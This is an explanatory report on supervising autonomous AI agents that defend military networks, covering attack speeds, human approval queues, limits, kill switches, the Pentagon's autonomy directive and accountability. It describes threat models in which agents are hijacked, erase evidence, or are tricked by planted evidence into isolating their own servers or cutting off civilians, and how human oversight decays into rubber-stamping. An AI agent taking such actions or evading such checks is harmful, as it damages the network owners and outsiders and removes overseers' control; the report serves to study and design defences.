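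An attacker could use false evidence to trigger automated responses until the software reaches its hourly limit, then begin the real intrusion while the software can't respond. The software should therefore call the watch officer as soon as it reaches the limit, and the officer needs authority to raise the limit.

**Records that the agent cannot alter** keep a hijacked agent from erasing evidence of what it did. They belong on a separate system, where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. Keeping everything an agent reads is expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full text. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. It can reveal tampering, but it can't restore the original text or show whether that text was true.

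IRON's kill switch and undo function could limit the damage too, unless the attacker had also taken over the system that runs them. One of GAO's policy options is to keep a fallback, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, for critical functions. The watch officer could then switch off a hijacked agent without leaving the network undefended.

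## Can people supervise a defence that works in seconds?

Kill switches, hourly limits and manual fallbacks all depend on a watch officer noticing trouble in time. Some intruders now do serious damage within minutes, and a faulty automated defence can do the same, so the officer may have only minutes to notice either problem.

### How fast intruders move

Security companies often measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time it takes to get from the first computer to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes. In another report, published in August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The company sells automated defences, so it has a reason to publicise the fastest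 cases.

Criminals have also become faster at working together. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another, such as a ransomware gang. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher therefore advises defenders to treat even a routine malware alert as a sign of a more serious attack.

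Other intruders act more slowly. In the same investigations, the median intruder spent 14 days in a network undetected, and the median for espionage was 122 days. If a spy has been reading a headquarters' email for four months, the three minutes an officer might take to approve a response make little difference.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers can already use AI to cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC warned of a further step up after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports.

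The effect on real attacks is recent. In early November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the surge in flaws that software makers were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using software intended for authorised security tests, which runs AI agents through a break-in. These tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

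However, the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A second proof of identity at login, for example, might have prevented the supply-office theft. But prevention won't stop every attack. Kutscher reports that criminals who trick staff over the telephone often get past such checks, and that this method accounted for 11% of intrusions in 2025. The NCSC also said that current AI attack tools are easy to detect, though that may change.

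### When approval comes too late

Whether an analyst has time to approve an action depends on how long the rest of the response takes. In Microsoft's QNET case, the software isolated a computer 128 seconds after first detecting the attack. If it had waited for approval, a 20-second review would have brought the total to 148 seconds, and a three-minute review to 308 seconds. The table compares these times with CrowdStrike's figures for 2025. The comparison assumes that the intruder is detected immediately, which favours the defence.

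| What the intruder does | Time taken | No approval (128 s) | Quick approval (148 s) | Careful approval (308 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Starts stealing data, in one case | 4 minutes | In time | In time | Too late |
| Average breakout | 29 minutes | In time | In time | In time |

Removing the analyst would not have stopped the fastest intruder, because the software alone was too slow. The average breakout time leaves plenty of room for a careful review. A three-minute delay for review would change the result only for intruders who do their damage between about two and five minutes after detection.

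But an analyst has to be free to start the review. If the request waits half an hour in a queue, isolation takes about 35 minutes, which is too late to stop the average breakout as well. A command may therefore gain more by shortening the queue than by hurrying its analysts.

### A thousand decisions a day

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 containment actions a day. If an analyst needs three minutes to review each one, the reviews take 50 hours, more than six people could complete in eight-hour shifts. If each review takes 20 seconds, one person could do them all in about five and a half hours.

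A 20-second review is mostly a formality. An analyst can read the alert and perhaps catch an obviously wrong proposal, such as disabling the commander's account over one mistyped password. Three minutes might be enough to check the logs or phone the clerk. Finding out whether the airfield needs the file server tonight could take longer.

The daily total also doesn't show how many proposals can arrive at once. If an attack produces 600 together and four analysts are on watch, they need seven and a half hours to review them carefully, or 50 minutes at 20 seconds per proposal. They could approve all 600 as a batch, but if the evidence was false, that one decision would take a whole headquarters offline.

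There may be more to review in future and too few people to do it. CrowdStrike's August report found that leads set off by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000.

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and some of them reject actions that were right. Suppose they accept 87.5% of right actions and stop 75% of wrong ones, the middle of the ranges for experienced analysts in Amazon's records. The value of reviewing 1,000 proposals then depends on how often the software is right:

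| Share of proposals that are right | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 375 of 500 | 63 of 500 |
| 95% | 38 of 50 | 119 of 950 |
| 99% | 8 of 10 | 124 of 990 |

The analysts are very useful when half the proposals are wrong, but when only 1% are wrong, they refuse about 16 good actions for every bad one they stop. Review could still be worthwhile for the flight server, because wrongly isolating it does great harm, but it might do more harm than good for laptops.

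These numbers assume that analysts form their own opinion. If they can see the software's verdict, they may follow it, and would then refuse fewer good actions but also stop fewer bad ones. An analyst who can call the supply office could do much better than the figures in the table, because the clerk knows things that are not in the logs.

### What experts found in AI-written plans

A Finnish study shows what knowledgeable reviewers can add when they have time. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen asked AI agents to plan the defence of a fictional country's networks in Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise. They built five agents of increasing complexity, ran each on three language models, and compared the 15 resulting plans with reports from the 17 human teams in the exercise. Three experts who had led national teams also scored the plans.

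The best agent's plan scored 7 out of 10. Running on GPT-5, that agent got full marks for deciding which systems to protect first. The other agents invented some of the systems, gave incomplete lists, or both. One agent had an extra tool for testing and improving the best plan, but it focused on partly invented technical details and no longer gave a complete list of systems. This matches the finding that agents made their alert decisions worse when asked to check them, so automated review is not a reliable substitute for human review.

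Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot without experience. The agents proposed teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones, and a reviewer who had never taken part in the exercise might not have known that was unusual. Sarjakivi and Moilanen also ran each agent three times and kept the best plan, so the scores probably overstate how well a single unsupervised run would do.

The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may make up less information. The study also tested planning before an attack, when people have time to read. A commander would most need to know how often a tired analyst would wrongly approve isolating a system, but the study did not measure this.

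### Is the person now the weak point?

In May 2026, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, argued that human approval can put defenders at a disadvantage in a narrow class of decisions. AI can gather and interpret data almost instantly, but the response still has to wait for a person to decide, and an adversary may not accept the same delay. Review adds little safety unless the reviewer repeats all the software's work, which takes up most of the time the software saved. Under pressure, people start to approve everything, and review then delays the defence without making it safer.

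The essay gives two examples of such rubber-stamping, neither from network defence. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to make the changes for them. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the escorts often did not understand the changes. In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine and Local Call, an AI system called Lavender produced target lists that Israeli operators relied on but had no time to verify.

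The two cases call for different remedies. The operators in Gaza lacked time, but more time alone would not have helped the escorts, who didn't have the skill to judge the engineers' work. A night watch could lack time, skill or both.

The essay's main example of the speed problem, approving patches written by AI, is less convincing. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first known attack fell from about a month in 2025 to a day in 2026. But many attacks begin before there is a patch to approve, so faster approval would not have stopped them. Kutscher estimates that attackers exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch is available, and CrowdStrike found that attackers had exploited 42% of flaws before their public disclosure.

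For other flaws, defenders often have hours or days. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on flaws with published attack code came within 48 hours of the code's release. That is too little time for a week of testing but usually enough for an hour of review. Bad patches can also cause outages, as several organisations found in November.

The argument is stronger for isolating an ordinary computer when an intruder is about to spread, because the action is easy to reverse, it affects few people, and a delay of a few minutes can matter. The essay calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and narrow effects from broad ones. It also concedes that most autonomous systems have not yet had the testing that would justify trusting them.

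A month earlier, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University had warned of the opposite danger in *Losing the Loop*. They argue that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. The system also ranks and filters the information before anyone sees it, so even an attentive officer chooses from options the software has already narrowed down. People may then judge the result using data from the same system.

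That last problem could arise in the supply office. If the software isolates the file server, the server's alerts stop and the response appears to have worked. But the alerts would have stopped whether or not there was an intruder, because an isolated server can't send anything to the rest of the network. The screen also doesn't show that the airfield's fuel requests have stopped, so someone has to ask the airfield to find out.

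Annett and Giordano call the effects on people's thinking "measurable" but give no measurements, and they write about warfare in general. A command could test its own analysts for these effects by mixing a few deliberately wrong proposals into the queue and preventing the software from carrying them out. If analysts rejected 18 of 20 in January but only 9 of 20 in June, either they had begun to trust the software too much or they had too little time.

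The two sides agree that a person who only signs off on the system's decisions is no safeguard. According to the essay, defenders should slow or narrow the system until people can review its decisions properly, or else admit that it is autonomous and design controls for that. Annett and Giordano want people to stay actively involved, with compulsory human checks once a situation passes set thresholds. They would allow more autonomy when time is short and require more human involvement when the risk is high. An attack on the flight server is both urgent and risky, and their model leaves open which rule takes priority.

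In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, the British agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt may do the attacker little harm. A defender often can't tell whether an action succeeded, and a wrong one can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

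Weighing each of 1,000 actions a day brings back the 50-hour problem. Chismon does not rule out automation but recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence. The NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, a system that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks.

### Matching supervision to the decision

The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For the supply office, the answers might look like this:

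| | Isolate the clerk's computer | Isolate the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One computer | Everyone who uses the server |
| Impact | One clerk stops work | The office and the fuel requests stop |
| Criticality | Low on most nights | High when flights depend on it |
| Predictability | Staff know what will happen | Some dependencies may be unknown |
| Reversibility | Reconnect it | Reconnect it, but the aircraft are still late |

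A command can therefore supervise the two actions differently. It has four main ways to involve people, and can use several at once:

| Arrangement | Main weakness | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Queues and hurried reviews | Rare actions with wide or lasting effects, such as isolating a server or wiping a disk |
| Set limits in advance | Nobody can foresee every situation | Frequent, urgent and reversible actions on ordinary computers |
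| Watch and be ready to stop | Attention drifts, and some harm comes before the stop | Actions whose harm builds up slowly, and agents that are new to the network |
| Review afterwards | The harm has already happened | Actions that do little harm even when wrong |

**Approving each action** works much better when there are few actions to approve. If limits set in advance cover 950 of the 1,000 daily actions, analysts can review the other 50 in a little over eight hours, spending ten minutes on each. Ten minutes is long enough to telephone the unit that depends on a server.

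**Limits set in advance** let people make the decision before an attack, when there is less pressure. *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, Scherrenburg's paper for NATO's command-and-control centre, describes automated systems that act when every part of a dashboard shows green. In the supply office, the software might check that the target is a workstation, that only one person uses it and that no current mission needs it. Scherrenburg warns that such systems are risky in circumstances their designers did not foresee. They can also go wrong in familiar circumstances if their information is out of date, for instance if nobody has updated the mission list since last week.

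**Watching** lets people limit harm that builds up over time. If wrongly isolating the flight server does 50 units of harm an hour, an officer who reverses it after ten minutes limits the harm to about 8 units. If nobody notices between 02:41 and 08:00, the harm exceeds 250 units.

An officer who watches a screen for weeks without seeing anything go wrong may miss a serious mistake when it happens. Annett and Giordano write that "passive monitoring is insufficient" and call for set points at which people must intervene or review. For example, the officer might have to open three of the system's recent actions every half hour and record whether each was justified. If Task Force Lexington's daily check-ins were the only check, they would be closer to reviewing actions afterwards than to watching them as they happen.

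**Reviewing a sample afterwards** can reveal a pattern of mistakes. Suppose 2% of the day's 1,000 actions are wrong and an analyst examines 50 at random, which takes two and a half hours. The sample has a 64% chance of including at least one mistake, and repeating this for three days raises the chance to 95%. Such reviews can show that the software keeps isolating people who work late, but they do little to help a clerk who was isolated the night before.

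The right level of autonomy can change with the situation. Sarjakivi and Moilanen compare delegating to an agent with delegating to a junior colleague, where it matters how much error and delay are acceptable and how much harm a mistake would do. They suggest treating autonomy as a slider that an experienced person controls, so an officer could lower it before a deployment.

### Training operators and commanders

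In November 2026, the Pentagon announced that AI would become "a fundamental requirement in training" for all 79 of its defined cybersecurity roles. Vincent reports that Mark Gorak, a senior official who works on the cyber workforce, also wants to hire people based on what they can do. Candidates would perform a job's tasks on a cyber range, a practice network, with help from AI and a strict time limit.

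Gorak did not say what the AI training would contain, and learning to use a tool is different from learning to supervise it. A timed test could reward candidates who accept the AI's suggestions without checking them. The Pentagon would learn more from a test in which some of the suggestions were wrong.

Annett and Giordano argue that operators need to understand both the technology and how it shapes their thinking. For a defensive agent, that means learning how it tends to fail. If the agent often closes cases when a search returns nothing, operators should check where it searched. If it always reports the same confidence, they can ignore the number. Because agents can support a false diagnosis with accurate details, operators should also check explanations against a source the agent did not write, such as the firewall's own log.

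Operators also need to practise **stopping and reversing the agent**. The faulty rule isolated 150 computers in five minutes, but if an officer had stopped the agent after one minute, it would have isolated only 30. An unannounced exercise could measure how quickly the officer stops the agent. It could then hide one compromised computer among those awaiting reconnection, to test whether the officer checks them before restoring them all.

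Staff who rarely investigate alerts themselves may forget how, so they need regular shifts without the agent. On such a shift, four analysts working eight hours could review 640 of the day's 1,000 cases at three minutes each. They would have to choose which 360 to leave, and it is better to find out about this shortfall in an exercise than after an attacker has hijacked the agent.

Commanders need less technical training but more practice in judging the effect on the mission. An operator can explain what isolating the file server would do to the network, but the commander has to decide whether tonight's flights matter more than the shipping records. Exercises should include cases in which the best choice is to leave a real intruder connected, under close watch, until the aircraft have taken off.

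## Who may let a machine act alone, and who answers for its mistakes?

A commander who lets software isolate computers overnight needs the authority to do so, and someone will have to explain what happened if this stops the airfield's fuel requests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets rules for machines that choose a target and act on it, but it does not cover network defence.

### What the weapons directive requires

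The first exclusion in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is for "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that isolates the military's own computers would probably fall outside it even without the first exclusion. The earlier version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had a similar cyberspace exclusion.

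The directive's definition of an unintended engagement wouldn't fit network defence well either. It covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Disconnecting one of the Army's own servers is not a use of force, even if it delays flights.

The directive is still a useful comparison, because it shows what the Pentagon requires when a machine might hit the wrong target:

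| Requirement for weapons | Equivalent in network defence |
|---|---|
| Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | People decide which computers the software may isolate, and when |
| The weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator | The software stops at the edge of its assigned network or asks the watch officer |
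| Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt | Tests against intruders who plant false evidence |
| Further tests when the system or its surroundings change | New tests after retraining, a change of model or a deployment |
| Operators can see the system's status and switch functions off | A screen that lists every isolated computer, and a kill switch |

The directive allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to approve each action. However, three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding.

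Some autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. They include supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target only equipment. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. Automated network defence resembles both kinds. If the Pentagon deleted the cyberspace exclusion and changed nothing else, a system like IRON might face stricter testing but could still be exempt from the senior review.

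The comparison with defending a ship is flawed, though. An automatic gun built to shoot down incoming missiles may hit nothing if it fires at a false target. Software that defends a network mostly acts on its owner's computers, so whenever it isolates one by mistake, it takes a friendly computer offline.

The directive may have changed recently. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In a June memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

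The memorandum contains no request to change the cyberspace exclusion. Outside proposals have focused on definitions. Tan (2026) calls for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A wider definition would not bring network defence under the directive unless the Pentagon also removed the exclusion.

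### What applies to network defence instead

Three kinds of permission matter for a defensive agent on the DODIN:

- **Orders**, such as the standing order for internal measures, give a command authority to act. The command can't give software more authority than it has itself.
- **Accreditation** allows a system to run on the network.
- **Local policy** settles which actions the software may take without approval. For the Army's agents, a governance board within Army Cyber Command makes that decision task by task.

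An agent needs all three. IRON could be accredited to run on the Army's network and still lack permission to isolate a server on its own.

The June memorandum adds general requirements that, unlike the weapons directive, apply to network defence. AI systems across the national security agencies must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means people can monitor a system and its results and correct it when necessary, so human supervision would be enough to meet that requirement.

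The memorandum also ordered two sets of more detailed rules. The first, due by 3 September, is a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, a category that covers many military networks. The second, due for White House review by 3 October, is a set of standard methods for testing AI. These rules could affect IRON more than a new weapons directive would, especially if they set error rates that an agent must meet before it can act alone. It is unclear whether either set is finished.

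### Where the authority stops

Isolating SUP-14 needs nobody's permission outside the military. That changes as the action moves further from the supply office:

| Where the action takes effect | Permission needed |
|---|---|
| The supply office's own computer | The standing order and local policy |
| A server that three other commands use | Coordination through the Cyber Defense Command |
| A contractor's cloud service | The contractor's consent, perhaps given in its contract |
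| An ally's part of a shared network | The ally's consent, within its own laws |
| The attacker's rented server | A separate order for a response action |

An agent may be able to reach systems it has no authority over. Suppose the contractor that runs the parts catalogue gives the supply office an administrator account for fixing faulty orders. That account might also be able to shut down the contractor's server, even though the contractor never agreed to that use. The agent's list of permitted targets should therefore come from orders and agreements, not from a scan of everything its passwords can open.

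The rented server is the hardest case. It probably belongs to a hosting company that knows nothing about the theft, and other customers may be using it. If the company is in a third country, disabling the server affects a state that has no part in the dispute.

In an armed conflict, disabling it might also count as an "attack", which would make it subject to the strictest rules of the law of war. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by two Dutch military scholars, explains that the governing treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or defence", so calling an action defensive does not exempt it. Those who plan an attack must verify the target and take precautions to spare civilians. States disagree about whether purely digital disruption is violent enough to count as an attack.

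Isolating SUP-14 would hardly raise these questions, because it is not an act against the adversary. This is a strong legal reason to keep an autonomous agent inside its own network. A clerk loses a night's work if a detector wrongly flags SUP-14, but an agent that mistakes a foreign server for the attacker's may break into an innocent company's computer.

### An internal action that affects civilians

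A defensive agent that acts only inside a military network can still affect people outside it. Suppose the military runs a server that checks prescriptions for soldiers' families, and 300 civilian pharmacies consult it through software hosted by a commercial cloud provider. At 02:41, the agent detects an intruder sending files to an address at the same provider. Because the provider's customers can switch addresses within minutes, the agent blocks the provider's entire address range at the military's firewall, which also cuts off the pharmacies.

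The firewall belongs to the military and the agent has sent no command to anyone else's computer, so this is an internal measure. Nobody notices overnight, and when the pharmacies open at 08:00, their requests start to fail. If each pharmacy normally sends four requests an hour, 1,200 prescriptions an hour go unchecked until someone finds the cause.

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a way to catch such cases before the agent acts. People first define an "autonomy envelope", which lists the actions the agent may take, the systems it must never touch, how long an action may last and what the agent does if its sensors fail. An "escalation threshold" then sends a decision to a person if any one of four tests fails:

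*t* > *T*, or confidence < *τ*C, or risk > *τ*R, or externality > *τ*X

Here *t* is presumably the time an action has lasted, and externality is its effect on outsiders. Suppose the limits are 30 minutes, 90% confidence, 10 units of harm to the military and no effect on outsiders. For four possible actions, all at 95% confidence, the tests might give these results:

| Action | Harm to the military if wrong | Outsiders affected | Result |
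|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate SUP-14 | 1 | None | Act |
| Isolate the flight server | 200 | None | Ask a person |
| Block the intruder's current address | 1 | None | Act |
| Block the provider's entire range | 5 | 300 pharmacies | Ask a person |

The time limit would also help. Unless someone renewed the block after 30 minutes, it would end at 03:11, hours before the pharmacies opened. The intruder could then resume the theft, however.

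The tests work only if the agent has information about the pharmacies. Otherwise it will score the effect on outsiders as zero and go ahead with the block. The pharmacies' dependence on the range is easier to find than many military dependencies, because their requests pass through the firewall. Before imposing a block, the agent could check the past month's traffic for anyone who uses the range.

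Escalating when any test fails can also send too many decisions to people. If each of the four tests wrongly fails 5% of good actions, and their errors are independent, about 18.5% of good actions will go to a person for review. With 1,000 good actions a day, that is 185 reviews, or more than nine hours' work at three minutes each. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend measuring how often a system escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should.

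They also want operators to warn their neighbours through channels agreed in advance. A message to the pharmacies' technical support desk at 02:42 would give someone more than five hours to object.

International agreements offer little help with a case like this. Yazdinejad and colleagues compared AI principles from the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly wealthy countries, with the United Nations' work on how states should behave in cyberspace. The agreements support responsibility, safety and cooperation but set few practical limits on automated defence. The UN's work also mostly addresses deliberate state actions, whereas an automatic block can disrupt a foreign service unintentionally.

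### The Army's 2026 wargame

The U.S. Army has begun to consider whether its own limits should change in wartime. On 27 April 2026, it brought executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, helped design and moderate it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

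Axios named 12 of the companies: Amazon Web Services, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, Darktrace, Google, Mattermost Federal, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Veria Labs and Wiz. The other two asked to remain anonymous.

The scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary used AI to launch repeated waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing products could help and how to deal with the weaknesses of its old, mismatched networks. They also discussed how to lure and manipulate the adversary's AI agents, and which defensive processes the Army could eventually automate completely.

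The exercise was a seminar. Breaking Defense reports that each executive suggested how to handle the crisis and then took questions from officers and officials. If the half day lasted four hours, each company had about 17 minutes, minus its share of the time taken by opening speeches. Nobody simulated the attacks move by move, so the exercise didn't test whether an agent would isolate the wrong server.

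The scenario also favoured giving software more authority, which looks unavoidable if attacks are too fast for people to respond to. The discussion might have been different if the adversary in the scenario had planted evidence to make the Army disconnect its own servers. Many of the companies also sell automated defences. One of them, Amazon Web Services, was later one of the two companies the Army chose for Project Griffin.

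The exercise was still useful for finding gaps in policy. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. The biggest was deciding how much risk to accept from agents, which he called a "risk acceptance continuum". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might have "a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in peacetime.

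### Does war justify more autonomy?

The argument for a continuum is that delay costs more in war. In the formula for acting without approval, a larger *L* (the damage an intruder does while the officer decides) lowers the confidence that the software needs. But war can also raise *D*, the harm from isolating the wrong system. For the flight server, the result depends on which of them rises more:

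| Situation | Harm of a wrong isolation (*D*) | Damage from waiting (*L*) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| War, only waiting costs more | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| War, both cost four times as much | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| War, and troops in combat depend on the flights | 2,000 | 200 | 91% |

In the last case, the software should have less freedom than in peacetime, so a single wartime setting for the whole network would be a mistake. Isolating the clerk's laptop requires only 2% confidence even in peacetime, so the Army could already let software isolate laptops.

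In war, the adversary also has more reason to plant false evidence that tricks the machine into a wrong action. If the Army has lowered the confidence the machine needs to act from 80% to 50%, less convincing evidence can be enough to trigger one.

Someone also has to decide when wartime rules begin. Cyberattacks may start before governments agree that they are at war, so wartime rules that depend on a formal declaration could take effect too late. If the software switched to those rules by itself when attacks increased, an adversary could stage a burst of low-effort attacks to loosen the limits, then plant the evidence it wanted the software to act on. It would be safer for a named commander to make the change and for it to expire after a set time.

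### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the agent isolates the file server at 02:41, and the airfield's fuel requests stop. Nobody chose that action at that moment, but at least four people made decisions that led to it or let it continue:

| Person | Decision | When that person has most to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Let the agent isolate servers at night | The commander knew about the fuel requests, or never asked what the server did |
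| Watch officer | Left the server isolated | The airfield called, and the officer did nothing |
| Developer | Built and tested the agent | The agent ignored a rule that protected the server |
| Accrediting official | Accepted the risk of running the agent | The official had seen no tests on servers like this one |

Under the Pentagon's AI principles, which the weapons directive reprints, its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. They can't simply blame the software, but the principles don't specify which person should answer for a mistake.

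The June memorandum does not settle the question either. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it places accountability for the use of AI in the military chain of command instead of with an outside regulator. But the sentence that makes commanders accountable covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention a defence that disconnects the wrong server. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a pharmacy that lost business could not use it to claim compensation.

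The memorandum is more specific about developers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could prevent a supplier from sending out a faulty update that the military hasn't checked, but it could also delay an urgent fix. If the supplier reports a fault and the Army still hasn't approved the fix three days later, the Army shares responsibility for what the agent does in that time.

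Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that responsibility has to move back to the people who design and configure the system, because nobody approves its individual actions. They would require a tamper-resistant record that links each event to the data the agent used, its assessment and its action, along with the versions of the model and policy then in force. For the file server, the record might show that:

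- the agent was 83% confident that the server was under attack
- an administrator had lowered the required confidence from 95% to 80% on Monday
- the list of critical servers was nine days old and did not include this one

The first fact might lead investigators to the developer, if the agent's confidence proves unreliable. The second leads to the administrator and whoever authorised the change, and the third to whoever was supposed to keep the list current. A record like this makes the mistake traceable, but investigators must still decide how much blame each person deserves. Spreading responsibility across designers, suppliers and operators, as the proposal does, could let each of them blame the others. Before the agent starts work, a command can reduce that risk by naming one person to answer for each limit.

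### Trust, rules and experience

Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute offer one explanation for the lack of clear rules. Commands delay using agents they do not trust, so the armed forces gain little experience with them. Without that experience, policymakers can't tell whether a rule is too strict or too loose. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology, which increases the pressure to deploy agents before anyone has solved these problems.

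Mistakes can make the cycle harder to break. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research showing that people forgive a colleague's mistake more readily than a machine's, and that the usual ways of rebuilding trust work less well for AI. An agent could therefore lose its authority after one outage on the eve of a deployment, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the watch officers do.

CISA and its partners published guidance on AI agents in May 2026, and the White House ordered its policy for national security systems a month later, so it is an overstatement to say that no organisation has specifically addressed the new challenges of autonomous AI. The Army can also gain some experience before letting agents act alone, by running them with their commands switched off or by supervising them closely, as Task Force Lexington does.

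That experience will be most useful for common, low-risk actions. If an agent correctly isolates 1,000 laptops during a quiet year, that is little evidence of how it would treat the flight server or behave while an enemy was trying to provoke it. The evidence for wartime rules would have to come largely from exercises, because a seminar like the one in April cannot supply it. The Army would learn more from an exercise in which one team tries to trick the other team's agents into disconnecting their own network.
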